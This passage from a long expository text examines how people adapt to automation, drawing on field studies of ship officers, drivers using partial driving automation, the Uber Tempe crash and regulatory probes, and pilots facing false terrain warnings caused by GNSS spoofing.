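The interviews also suggested a possible new problem. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches, and Ho, Lyons and colleagues thought this cue might change how pilots fly. A pilot could, for instance, start using the chevrons to judge how low she can go, which would make a last-resort system part of her normal flying. Officers made a similar change when they kept up their speed in fog because they had radar.

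### Ship bridges and the end of adaptation

Officers on a ship's bridge often have to reconcile instruments that disagree. Margareta Lützhöft, a mariner turned researcher, visited ships over several years for her 2004 doctoral thesis, *The technology is great when it works*. She found that officers did a lot of what she called integration work. They combined information from different displays, reconciled regulations with normal practice and fitted their own work around the machines'. They had to do this even on bridges sold as integrated, partly because manufacturers hadn't always combined the things mariners wanted together.

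Suppose an electronic chart regularly shows the ship slightly inland when it is lying alongside a quay. The officer knows that the chart is based on an old survey, so she can keep using it in this harbour by ignoring the offset and measuring her distance from the quay by radar. But if the GNSS receiver later develops an error of about the same size, she will probably blame the chart. Officers can also easily neglect to compare instruments when one has been right for a long time. The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, didn't compare their satellite position with the position from an independent radio-navigation receiver.

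In a 1994 study of new technology in three manufacturing and service organisations, Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski found that people made most changes to their working arrangements in a short period after the technology arrived. As they settled into routines, they made fewer changes, and problems they hadn't solved became part of normal practice. Later changes came in short bursts, usually after something had gone wrong or someone had discovered a new use for the equipment.

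This seems to conflict with Rasmussen's and Snook's theories, in which practice drifts gradually. Both could be right if people stop deliberately modifying their equipment but continue to take small shortcuts without thinking of them as changes. Researchers could test this by recording changes to settings and written procedures over several years, and separately observing how closely people follow the procedures.

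If Tyre and Orlikowski are right, the timing of a field study affects its findings. The anaesthetists were in their first months with the monitor and were still experimenting. The signallers had used ARS for at least five years, so their habits were probably fairly fixed. A manager who collects complaints a year after installation will also hear fewer than one who asks in the first month, because staff will have solved some problems and stopped noticing others.

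### Reasons, rates and causes

Fieldwork is particularly useful for finding out why people do things. One of Bhana's pilots wrote that he turned off the autopilot when programming it became too much work. A flight recorder would show only that he had turned it off, and an analyst might take this as distrust. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an earlier report on introducing a computer system in heart surgery, suggests that studying how people tailor equipment can also expose hidden patterns in how they combine data and make decisions. For instance, the windows that an anaesthetist always keeps open are a good guide to which readings she needs together.

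Fieldwork is much worse at measuring how often things happen. A problem that occurs in 5% of operations has about a one-in-three chance of never appearing in 22 operations. Balfe and colleagues observed only 36 hours of signalling in total, so they would probably have missed any rare fault in ARS. Observers can also affect what they measure. The researcher asked the signallers to ignore her, but some talked to her anyway, and she had to count those conversations as time not spent on signalling.

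Causes are difficult to separate because workplaces rarely change one thing at a time. The monitor that Cook and Woods studied differed from the old equipment in its displays and controls, how far it combined functions, and how much it automated. They could see that the anaesthetists had more to do at busy moments, but not how much each difference contributed. They also could not tell from 22 operations whether patients did better or worse than they would have with the old devices.

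## Driving records of motorists and test drivers

Researchers can fit a car with cameras and record for weeks where the driver looks and what her hands are doing, without an observer in the car. Most of these records concern partial driving automation, in which the car steers within its lane and keeps a set speed, slowing for traffic ahead. The driver has to keep watching the road and take over whenever the car can't handle a situation. Examples include Volvo's Pilot Assist, Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, leaving the steering to the driver.

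A motorist using partial automation has much the same job as Bainbridge's plant operator, but she usually has less training, no supervisor and a phone within reach. Carmakers therefore build in attention reminders, which prompt the driver to hold the wheel or look at the road. Cars can't detect attention directly, so some sense whether the driver's hands are turning the wheel slightly, and others use a camera to follow her head or eyes.

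### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras. After a training session, the volunteers used the cars as their own for four weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers ten drivers of a Volvo S90. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

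The size of the change is less certain. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally said that after a month, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. After correcting errors in the video coding, IIHS changed the figure to 17 times and described it as a comparison with the start of the study. That description seems to be wrong. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed a later version of the data on the same ten drivers and found that the odds during the last two weeks were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The odds with Pilot Assist in those two weeks were about 9.6 times as high as in the first two weeks of using it.

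Both ratios are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for about one hour of the analysed footage. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or just under four minutes.

The 2024 study added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and about 8,600 miles, all on limited-access roads such as motorways. Volvo's software changed between the groups. The study measured how often drivers did visual-manual tasks, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or pressing buttons on the console.

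| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time on visual-manual tasks with Pilot Assist | Time on visual-manual tasks in manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

Groups A and B seem to have been cautious at first, since they did fewer of these tasks with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second half of the month, they did more. Group A's drivers took their hands off the wheel and used their phones, while group B's drivers nearly always kept a hand on the wheel but spent much more time on things like eating and grooming.

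Some of this change may have occurred because drivers who disliked Pilot Assist could stop using it, so that those still using it in the second half of the month were the ones most comfortable with it. Reagan and colleagues suggested in 2021 that drivers who tried the automation cautiously and then gave it up probably made the difference larger.

Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. For this group, unlike the others, the researchers had recruited people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways, and the introductory training emphasised the automation's benefits rather than its limits. The cars also had newer software, which kept the steering active in more places and gave more urgent reminders. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues suggest in the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation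 among three samples of drivers* (2025), that the difference in distraction may be because these people drove extensively on roads where the system works well.

The hours in the table support this. In the first two weeks, drivers in group C used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. Group C may have gone through the same cautious phase in a few days, too quickly to show up in a two-week average. Or its drivers may never have been cautious, perhaps because of their training. Plotting distraction against hours of use instead of weeks could help show which explanation is right.

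### How Tesla drivers learned the reminder

The Volvo study measured what drivers did between reminders, while *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied the reminders. Its 14 participants, who had never used partial automation, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders.

These cars had a camera facing the driver, but at the time Autopilot didn't use it to monitor attention. It relied on a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the reminder went through these stages, sometimes skipping one:

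1. A written message told the driver to turn the wheel slightly, and a blue light flashed at the top of the display.
2. After up to about 15 seconds, the hands in the icon turned red and a tone sounded.
3. Two tones sounded, followed quickly by a continuous one.
4. The car slowed down, and the driver couldn't use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip. This is called a lockout.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
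|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

If drivers had learned to stay attentive, both kinds of reminder should have become less frequent. If they had learned only how long they could ignore the car, they would still have set off first-stage reminders but stopped them before they escalated. The table fits the second explanation much better. By week 4, drivers set off a first-stage reminder about every three miles.

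Drivers' behavior around the reminders changed in the same direction. Between weeks 1 and 4, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points in the seconds before, during and after a first-stage reminder. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing other activities each rose by 9 points. Drivers were no faster to put their hands back on the wheel after a reminder began, but they took them off about a second sooner once it ended.

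The reminder was also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage reminders that analysts could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. Drivers silenced 3% of all reminders with a knee or another part of the body, and 14% with the scroll wheels on the steering wheel, which the car also accepted. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned against training drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

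This discovery-compensation cycle takes less than a month. Tesla added the reminder to cope with inattentive drivers, the drivers learned its timing, and a quick response to it was no longer good evidence that they were watching the road.

The change could still have made them safer, because shorter lapses are less dangerous. Suppose a driver looks away for 60 seconds in every ten minutes, and can avoid a hazard only if she sees it within two seconds. If she looks away four times for 15 seconds each, there is an 8.7% chance that she sees a randomly timed hazard too late. If she looks away twenty times for three seconds each, the chance is only 3.3%. But if these short lapses become three times as frequent, it rises to 10%. Mueller and colleagues can't show whether the change made drivers safer overall, because they analysed behaviour only around the reminders and not over whole trips.

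The fall in lockouts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one driver had 12 of the 16 and the trend mostly reflects that person learning to avoid them. Lockouts do seem to have affected this driver's behavior, since the driver responded faster as the month went on, but 14 people are too few to estimate how many motorists need such a strong deterrent.

### Learning where the car fails

A driver can know when a reminder will come without knowing where the automation will fail. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next), kept a diary of six months of driving a Tesla Model S and published the results in 2017. She gradually learned the automation's weaknesses, but software updates changed how the car behaved, and it surprised her in situations she thought she understood.

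Endsley also described mode confusion and a tendency to become distracted. Her awareness of the road varied more than in ordinary driving, and she had to decide repeatedly when to step in rather than steer continuously. The diary is poor evidence of how often such problems occur, because it covers one car and one driver who was far better prepared than most. But if an expert who was looking for changes could be surprised, an ordinary owner could be too.

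A software update can make what a driver has learned about a car misleading, even if it improves the car overall. Suppose a driver knows that her car drifts towards exit ramps, so she grips the wheel at each one. If an update fixes the drift but makes the car brake sharply under some bridges, she will be paying extra attention at the ramps instead of the bridges. The cars in Mueller and colleagues' study ran 12 software versions during the project. When Volvo updated the S90s in 2017, the dealer's paperwork gave little detail, and a researcher had to take a test drive to find out that the automated steering now stayed on in tunnels and curves where it used to drop out.

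Drivers can also forget a system's limits even when the system hasn't changed. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 15 people read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system gradually lost the limits they had read about but never met on the road. Walker and colleagues conclude that experience should be measured by the variety of situations a driver has met, not by distance or time. A motorist who drives the same stretch of highway every day resembles the laboratory participants whose automation had constant reliability and who missed more of its failures.

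Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control stops responding to stationary objects when the car is traveling above 62 mph, because otherwise it might brake for bridges and road signs. Other systems, such as automatic emergency braking, may still respond, but not always in time. A driver could easily forget this limit, since she may have watched the car slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times without ever approaching a stopped vehicle at full speed. Her trust would be well calibrated for nearly all her driving but far too high for that case.

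### The Tempe crash

Uber employed test drivers to supervise the self-driving car it was developing and take over if it made a mistake, as motorists do with partial automation. At first, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded what the system did. In late 2017, Uber removed the second employee, so the driver had to watch the road and also mark events for engineers to review.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before braking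 hard, to avoid unnecessary emergency stops. The operator was supposed to compensate for such weaknesses, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, until about a second before the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. Uber prohibited operators from using phones and filmed them, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. In the NTSB's view, removing the second employee made this weak oversight worse.

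The second employee's job was not mainly to watch the road, so she might not have seen Herzberg in time. But a driver would find it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the car. Uber may not have recognised that the employee who kept records was also a check on the driver. Rasmussen described this kind of change, in which an organisation removes a layer of protection and sees no immediate effect. Uber's cars drove with one operator for about five months before the crash.

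The finding also partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that the word "complacency" blames the operator. The NTSB treated complacency as a foreseeable result of monotonous monitoring work and held the employer responsible for guarding against it. Afterwards, Uber put two people back in its test cars and began monitoring operators in real time.

### Investigations and recalls in late 2026

Private motorists have no employer to monitor them, so regulators have pressured carmakers. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all its cars on American roads, to better keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can change lanes and respond to traffic lights but still requires a fully attentive driver.

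In autumn 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had two large investigations of FSD under way. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, NHTSA upgraded the one on poor visibility to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars in March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is examining whether FSD detects when glare or dust is impairing its cameras and warns the driver appropriately. A failure to warn would be particularly dangerous for drivers who have learned to assume that the system is working properly unless it warns them.

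The other investigation, which began in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. The initial evidence was 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. Xinhua described the investigation as a preliminary evaluation that could lead to a recall. In June 2026 NHTSA also began investigating a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using a driver-assistance system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

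The Turkish news report *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* describes a letter in which Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi urged regulators to act on Tesla's Autopilot and FSD systems. He cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He also asked whether Tesla had assessed how well its safeguards work when drivers wear hats or sunglasses or block the cabin camera. A camera that watches the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention than a steering-wheel sensor does, but drivers can learn to defeat it too.

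In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, investigators hadn't independently confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash isn't yet evidence about either the software or its monitoring of drivers.

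NHTSA is investigating Ford too, after two cars using BlueCruise hit stopped cars in 2024. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reported that Ford's research in 2018 and 2019 found that some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or didn't respond to warnings. In an early trial of General Motors' similar system, 80% of participants missed critical cues when it disengaged, according to Jacobs. Ford says it improved its displays and messages before launch and has since found no sign that customers are confused.

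### Attention and crash rates

Reagan and colleagues say that, other things being equal, a distracted driver in a car that steers itself should be safer than an equally distracted driver in an ordinary car, but that nobody has demonstrated this. Drivers also become more distracted when they use the automation, which could cancel the benefit. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people using partial automation took up other tasks and then failed to recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one.

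Other evidence suggests that distraction is not the only way drivers adapt. Reagan and colleagues also cite McDonnell and others, who tested people before and after six weeks of driving with partial automation. After the six weeks, the drivers' workload was higher with the automation than without it, and it had fallen since their first automated drive only on a simple stretch of interstate. Drivers may therefore keep working hard to supervise the car on more complicated roads. The IIHS Volvo study included only limited-access roads, which carry about a third of American traffic, so its results may not apply to city streets.

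The volunteers may also have behaved better than ordinary owners, because they were driving borrowed cars and knew that cameras were recording them. Most were new to both the automation and the car, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of getting used to each. Four weeks was also too short to show whether habits had settled. Mueller and colleagues mention further research that follows Tesla owners in their own cars for longer, which should better show how drivers behave after months of use.

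Crash reports have the opposite problem, because they record harm but usually not how people drove before it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Even complete records would need a suitable comparison. Ford has reported three fatal crashes in which it suspected that its driver-assistance technology was on, and says BlueCruise has covered more than half a billion miles. These figures give at most 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This can't be compared with the rate for all American driving, because people use BlueCruise on highways, which have the lowest fatal crash rate of any roads. A fair comparison would need similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads, with the automation on and off.

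## Incident reports and surveys on false terrain warnings

Pilots and air traffic controllers file reports even on events that end without harm. Since 2023, many of these reports have concerned cockpit warnings to pull up when the ground is miles below. Manufacturers largely solved an earlier problem with false alarms by adding a map to the warning system. The new false alarms occur because the system needs a satellite position to use that map.

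### The first warnings and the map that improved them

A ground proximity warning system is meant to stop crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which usually happens in cloud or darkness. Airlines began fitting it in the 1970s. According to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the basic system uses a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the surface below, to measure the aircraft's height and how fast that height is changing. It combines these measurements with the positions of the flaps and landing gear and the signal from the radio beam that leads down to the runway.

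Because a radio altimeter points down, the basic system has no information about the ground ahead. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 240 knots (about 400 feet per second), 2,000 feet above a valley floor, towards a mountainside that rises a foot for every foot forward. The system can't detect the slope until the aircraft reaches the foot of it, five seconds before impact. Gentler slopes leave more time but cause false alarms. An aircraft descending normally over a ridge may close on the ground as fast as one that is about to hit the ridge, and for some seconds the altimeter readings are the same.

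Crews who regularly flew over ridges that triggered false terrain alerts landed safely each time, and some pilots began to check whether an alert was real before they responded. Checking is reasonable after dozens of nuisance alerts, but when the alert is real, it can use up all the time available to avoid the terrain.

In the 1990s manufacturers added a database of terrain, obstacles and runways to the ground proximity warning system. The enhanced system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with the database and projects caution and warning zones ahead, so it can warn of a mountain while the ground below is still flat. It also produces fewer nuisance alerts on normal approaches, because the database includes the runways. Airlines trained pilots to respond to warnings immediately, without first working out whether they were right.

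OPSGROUP credits ground proximity warnings with reducing these accidents to very low levels over several decades, and says crews used to trust the warnings highly. That trust seems to have been well calibrated, but it was based on the warnings' track record from a time when satellite positions were nearly always right. Pilots could learn that the warnings were reliable without learning which other equipment that reliability depended on.

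### Jamming and spoofing

GNSS signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, because each satellite transmits at about 50 watts from roughly 20,000 kilometres away. Jamming masks them with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position, altitude and time. In *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Clausnitzer (2024) pointed out that civil signals are easy to imitate because they are unencrypted and follow a public standard.

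Nearly all the spoofing that affects airliners comes from military units trying to confuse drones and missiles. OPSGROUP found no evidence that anyone had aimed it at civil aircraft. The first cluster of reports, from about 20 aircraft, came from around Baghdad in September 2023. By the following summer the eastern Mediterranean was the worst area.

Receivers compare satellite signals and can reject one that is inconsistent with the rest. But engineers designed this check to catch a single faulty satellite, so it misses a spoofer that imitates all of them consistently. A receiver could also reject a sudden jump in position, which in these incidents is typically 60 to 200 nautical miles or more. However, jamming often comes first, so when the false signals arrive, the receiver is searching for satellites again and has no recent position to compare them with.

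### From a false altitude to "pull up"

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 36,000 feet over a plateau that is 3,000 feet high.

1. Jamming makes the receiver lose the satellites.
2. The receiver picks up imitation signals and calculates that the aircraft is 500 feet above sea level.
3. It sends this altitude to other equipment, including the terrain warning computer.
4. The warning computer has a backup for horizontal position, the inertial reference system, which tracks the aircraft's movements without outside signals. But it relies on GPS for the altitude it compares with the terrain.
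5. Because 500 feet is lower than 3,000 feet, the computer treats the ground ahead as higher than the aircraft, and a loud voice says "pull up".

The basic warnings still work normally, because the radio altimeter doesn't use GPS.

Obeying the false warning can be dangerous. An aircraft at cruising altitude has little spare speed, and some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed fell rapidly into the red when they pulled up, which could lead to a stall. Passengers may not be wearing seat belts. There may also be another aircraft above, and the collision-avoidance system stops giving its usual instructions during a terrain response. Clausnitzer described pilots as having to choose between ignoring the alert and carrying out a mandatory manoeuvre, while an alarm sounds that they cannot mute or turn down.

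Even after the aircraft has left the area and the receiver has recovered, the terrain warning computer may still hold a wrong position or altitude. This is why some crews get a false alert hours later, on approach to their destination.

The receiver may also seem to have recovered when it hasn't. To calculate a position, it needs each satellite's orbit, which the satellite broadcasts with a time stamp. OPSGROUP gives an example in which a spoofer imitates satellites 13 to 20 while the real ones are below the horizon, and sends false orbits stamped a few hours into the future. After the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver uses the real satellites 1 to 10, and its position looks right. An hour or more later, some of the real satellites 13 to 20 rise. The receiver keeps the false orbits because their time stamps are later than those on the true orbits, and it combines them with genuine signals.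 It can reject one bad satellite, but as the good ones set, the position becomes steadily less accurate.

OPSGROUP thinks something like this may have happened to a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The flight encountered spoofing early on, and its recorded track was erratic for the rest of the journey. This explanation is an inference from the shape of the track, and receivers differ in when they replace old orbit data.

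### Why deselecting GPS doesn't protect the warning

Crews can set the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, to ignore GPS, but this only removes GPS from that system's own calculation of position. The receiver still sends false data to everything else connected to it, and the crew has no switch to isolate it. OPSGROUP found that many pilots thought the setting turned off the receiver and protected the terrain warning. Some weather radars get their GPS data from the terrain warning computer, so they can go wrong too. OPSGROUP counted at least 16 important aircraft systems that depend on GPS.

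A pilot can easily make the mistake of thinking that deselecting GPS also protects the terrain warning. If she deselects it in time, the map on her display stays in the right place, which is good evidence that the setting works, but only for the route. If she believes the terrain warning is protected too, she has more reason to obey a false "pull up" in cruise.

### What the 2024 workgroup collected

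OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, ran a six-week workgroup on spoofing in 2024 with 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials. Researchers in Zurich looked for false positions in the signals that aircraft broadcast about themselves, and estimated that spoofing affected about 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August. This method doesn't depend on anyone filing a report, but it misses spoofing that the software can't recognise, so the true number could be much higher.

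The workgroup also received 1,997 survey responses, nearly all from pilots. About 1,400 respondents said they were very or extremely concerned about the effect of spoofing on flight safety. OPSGROUP warned that although 74% of respondents had experienced spoofing, readers should not conclude that 74% of all flight crew had. It did not repeat this caution when it called the level of concern the survey's most worrying result, although worried pilots are surely more likely to respond.

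Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reports that the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents more than 160,000 pilots. 1,400 people would be less than 1% of a population that size. The true share of very worried pilots is presumably much higher than 1% and lower than 70%, but the survey data aren't enough to narrow that range.

The survey is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. OPSGROUP concluded that false warnings had become routine, that crews were treating warnings with suspicion and responding late, and that this was normalization of deviance. It based this partly on pilots' descriptions of unsafe situations but didn't publish them, so readers can't tell how many crews responded late.

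One air traffic control centre, which OPSGROUP doesn't name, counted 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing from its controllers from January to July 2024. Of these, 382 involved aircraft that needed vectors (headings given by a controller). There were 36 reports of terrain warnings and 8 of climbs that the crew hadn't coordinated with the controller.

A controller can't hear the cockpit alarm and learns of it only if the crew mentions it or the aircraft suddenly climbs, so the count may leave out crews who ignored an alarm. The share of affected aircraft that had a false terrain warning may therefore be higher than the recorded figure of under 2%. For the same reason, the share of crews who obeyed a false warning was probably lower than 8 in 36, even if all eight climbs were responses to terrain warnings.

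Crews can also report a problem less often because it has become common. OPSGROUP describes "spoofing fatigue" and quotes crews as saying, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting". Suppose encounters rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a month while the share that crews report falls from 60% to 30%. The authorities would still receive 600 reports a month and might think nothing had changed.

### Procedures that crews wrote for themselves

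Crews began to adapt before most manuals covered spoofing. In 2024 most of their guidance came in company memos, which OPSGROUP judged often insufficient or wrong. Some pilots set a mechanical watch before departure because spoofing could change the aircraft's clock. When the weather radar failed, some looked for lightning to find the storms. A handheld GPS receiver placed low in the cockpit, where the aircraft's structure shields it from transmitters near the horizon, could reveal a false position. OPSGROUP collected the better ideas as guidance, suggesting for example that crews use a waypoint rather than a time as the reminder to restore their settings, since the clock might be wrong.

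Pulling a circuit breaker to restart the terrain warning computer was a riskier workaround. A sizeable number of crews and airlines were doing this in flight without official approval. They told OPSGROUP that they had no more false warnings afterwards. That makes sense if the restart clears the stored data, but nobody seems to have counted how often it failed. Manufacturers and regulators worried that a pilot would leave her seat and pull the wrong breaker. On some aircraft, such as the Airbus A330, the crew can't reach the breakers in flight. OPSGROUP argued that an approved procedure would be safer than the improvised one, and I think that's right for aircraft whose manufacturer can show that the restart works.

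OPSGROUP also proposed changing the trained response so that pilots would take perhaps five seconds to assess a warning before acting. This would bring back a delay like the one the enhanced system had helped to remove. The delay would add almost no risk in cruise, but near the ground the risk depends on which part of the system gives the warning. If the look-ahead function gives 30 seconds' notice, a crew can probably use five of them safely. But a basic warning over the steep mountainside described earlier comes less than five seconds before impact.

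OPSGROUP therefore told crews to obey every basic warning immediately, and to discuss the difference between the two kinds of warning before the approach. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because both kinds can end with "pull up" and a startled pilot may have already heard several false warnings that day.

### Turning off the look-ahead warning

Many crews can silence the false alarms with a switch that inhibits the look-ahead function and leaves only the basic warnings active. A pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to use it. OPSGROUP recommends using it at cruising altitude if the airline's procedures allow.

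At 36,000 feet, turning off the look-ahead warning is an easy decision, because no mountain is that high and any such warning must be false. Turning it off prevents a dangerous manoeuvre and gives up almost no protection. But if the cabin loses pressure over mountains, the crew has to descend quickly and must remember to turn the warning back on while handling the emergency.

Deciding whether to restore the function is harder on approach. If the crew restores it while the computer still has a false altitude, the alarm may sound all the way to the runway. Crews who obey the alarm and try the approach again may get the same warning in the same place. If they leave the function off, they lose the warning that would give them the most time. In clear daylight they can look for the mountain themselves. At night or in cloud, when they most need the warning, they are also least able to tell whether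 it is false.

The ordinary altimeter can help because it works by air pressure and spoofing doesn't affect it. A crew can compare its reading with the minimum safe altitude for the area, which is high enough to clear all the terrain there. But this altitude varies by area, so the crew must first know roughly where the aircraft is, from ground beacons or a controller's radar. Restarting the computer would be better than either choice if it reliably restored correct warnings.

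### Official guidance and uncertain counts

The FAA published a resource guide on GNSS interference in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026. According to NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, the FAA revised the guide heavily after comments from the industry. Ryan's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* describes more detailed advice on recognising interference, including from false terrain warnings, and a reminder that the effects can continue after the aircraft leaves the affected area. Pilots should check their position against sources other than GNSS and prefer approaches that use ground equipment.

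RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) lists the effects on pilots that the FAA discusses, including mistrust of cockpit systems and late or inaccurate responses to alerts. In a passage that Hunt quotes, the FAA warns, "Once trust in these systems is lost, it can be difficult to regain." This fits the experiments in which trust fell quickly and recovered slowly. Some loss of trust is appropriate here, because a pilot who doubts look-ahead warnings after a spoofing encounter is better calibrated than one who doesn't. But her doubt becomes harmful if it extends to basic warnings, or to look-ahead warnings on flights far from any spoofing.

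In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a July 2026 post on the community site of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Franklin (2026) advises crews to cross-check their navigation sources, report every event and avoid concentrating so hard on a technical problem that they lose track of the flight. He mentions odd terrain warnings as a possible effect of jamming or spoofing but doesn't say when a crew may disregard one, which leaves that decision to the airlines' procedures.

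Other organisations have tried to make crews less dependent on GPS. The FAA (2026) is improving its network of distance-measuring beacons and keeping radars that can track aircraft when satellite positioning fails. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, Estonia, for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids.

It is difficult to say whether the problem grew between 2024 and 2026, because the available numbers count different things.

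| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | About 41,000 in a month, or 1,300 a day (summer 2024) | Flights that software identified as spoofed |
| FlightSafety | 900 a day (June 2025) | Spoofing reports worldwide, according to the FAA |
| Hunt | About 900 a day (April 2026) | Flights affected by GPS interference |
| Hunt | 1,704 (2025), then 421 (January and February 2026) | Reports of interference received by the Finnish authority |

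The 2025 figure comes from *GNSS Interference*, an article by the pilot-training company FlightSafety. The two figures of 900 a day match only by coincidence, or because one source calls a "report" what the other calls an "affected flight". Comparing 1,300 with 900 doesn't show that spoofing fell by a third, because the 2024 count covers one busy summer month and airlines change their routes when a war closes airspace.

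The Finnish reports rose from an average of 142 a month to about 210, which could mean more interference or pilots reporting it more conscientiously. Rates per flight are more useful because they account for changes in air traffic. FlightSafety cites the airlines' trade association, IATA, for a 65% rise in GNSS signal loss per 1,000 flights between the first halves of 2023 and 2024. Heavier traffic therefore can't explain the rise, though the figure doesn't separate spoofing from jamming.

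### The King Air accident in New Mexico

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, a Beech King Air air ambulance crashed near Lincoln, New Mexico, at 12:15 a.m. on 14 May 2026. It was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso to pick up a patient. Both pilots and two flight nurses died.

In UKFSC's *Beech C90 CFIT Following Loss of GPS* (2026), a Beech C90 crew reported losing GPS soon after take-off on a clear but very dark, moonless night. A controller told them they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude, and controllers then gave them headings to fly. AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in King Air Crash* (2026) reports that controllers also asked the military to stop the GPS jamming. Instrument approaches to the airport weren't authorised because its weather equipment was out of service, according to AVweb's *NTSB: GPS Jamming Active Before C90 Accident*.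 The crew eventually asked for a visual approach, and the aircraft hit a mountainside.

Investigators have good evidence that jamming caused the GPS failure. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that they attributed the malfunction to jamming and that pilots had received advance notice. AVweb adds that other aircraft had trouble too. FlightSafety notes that the preliminary report doesn't establish how far the GPS failure contributed to the crash. By the end, the crew meant to find the airport by eye, on a night when they could probably see very little of the terrain. A working GPS might have shown them how close the mountains were, but they might have hit the mountain even with one.

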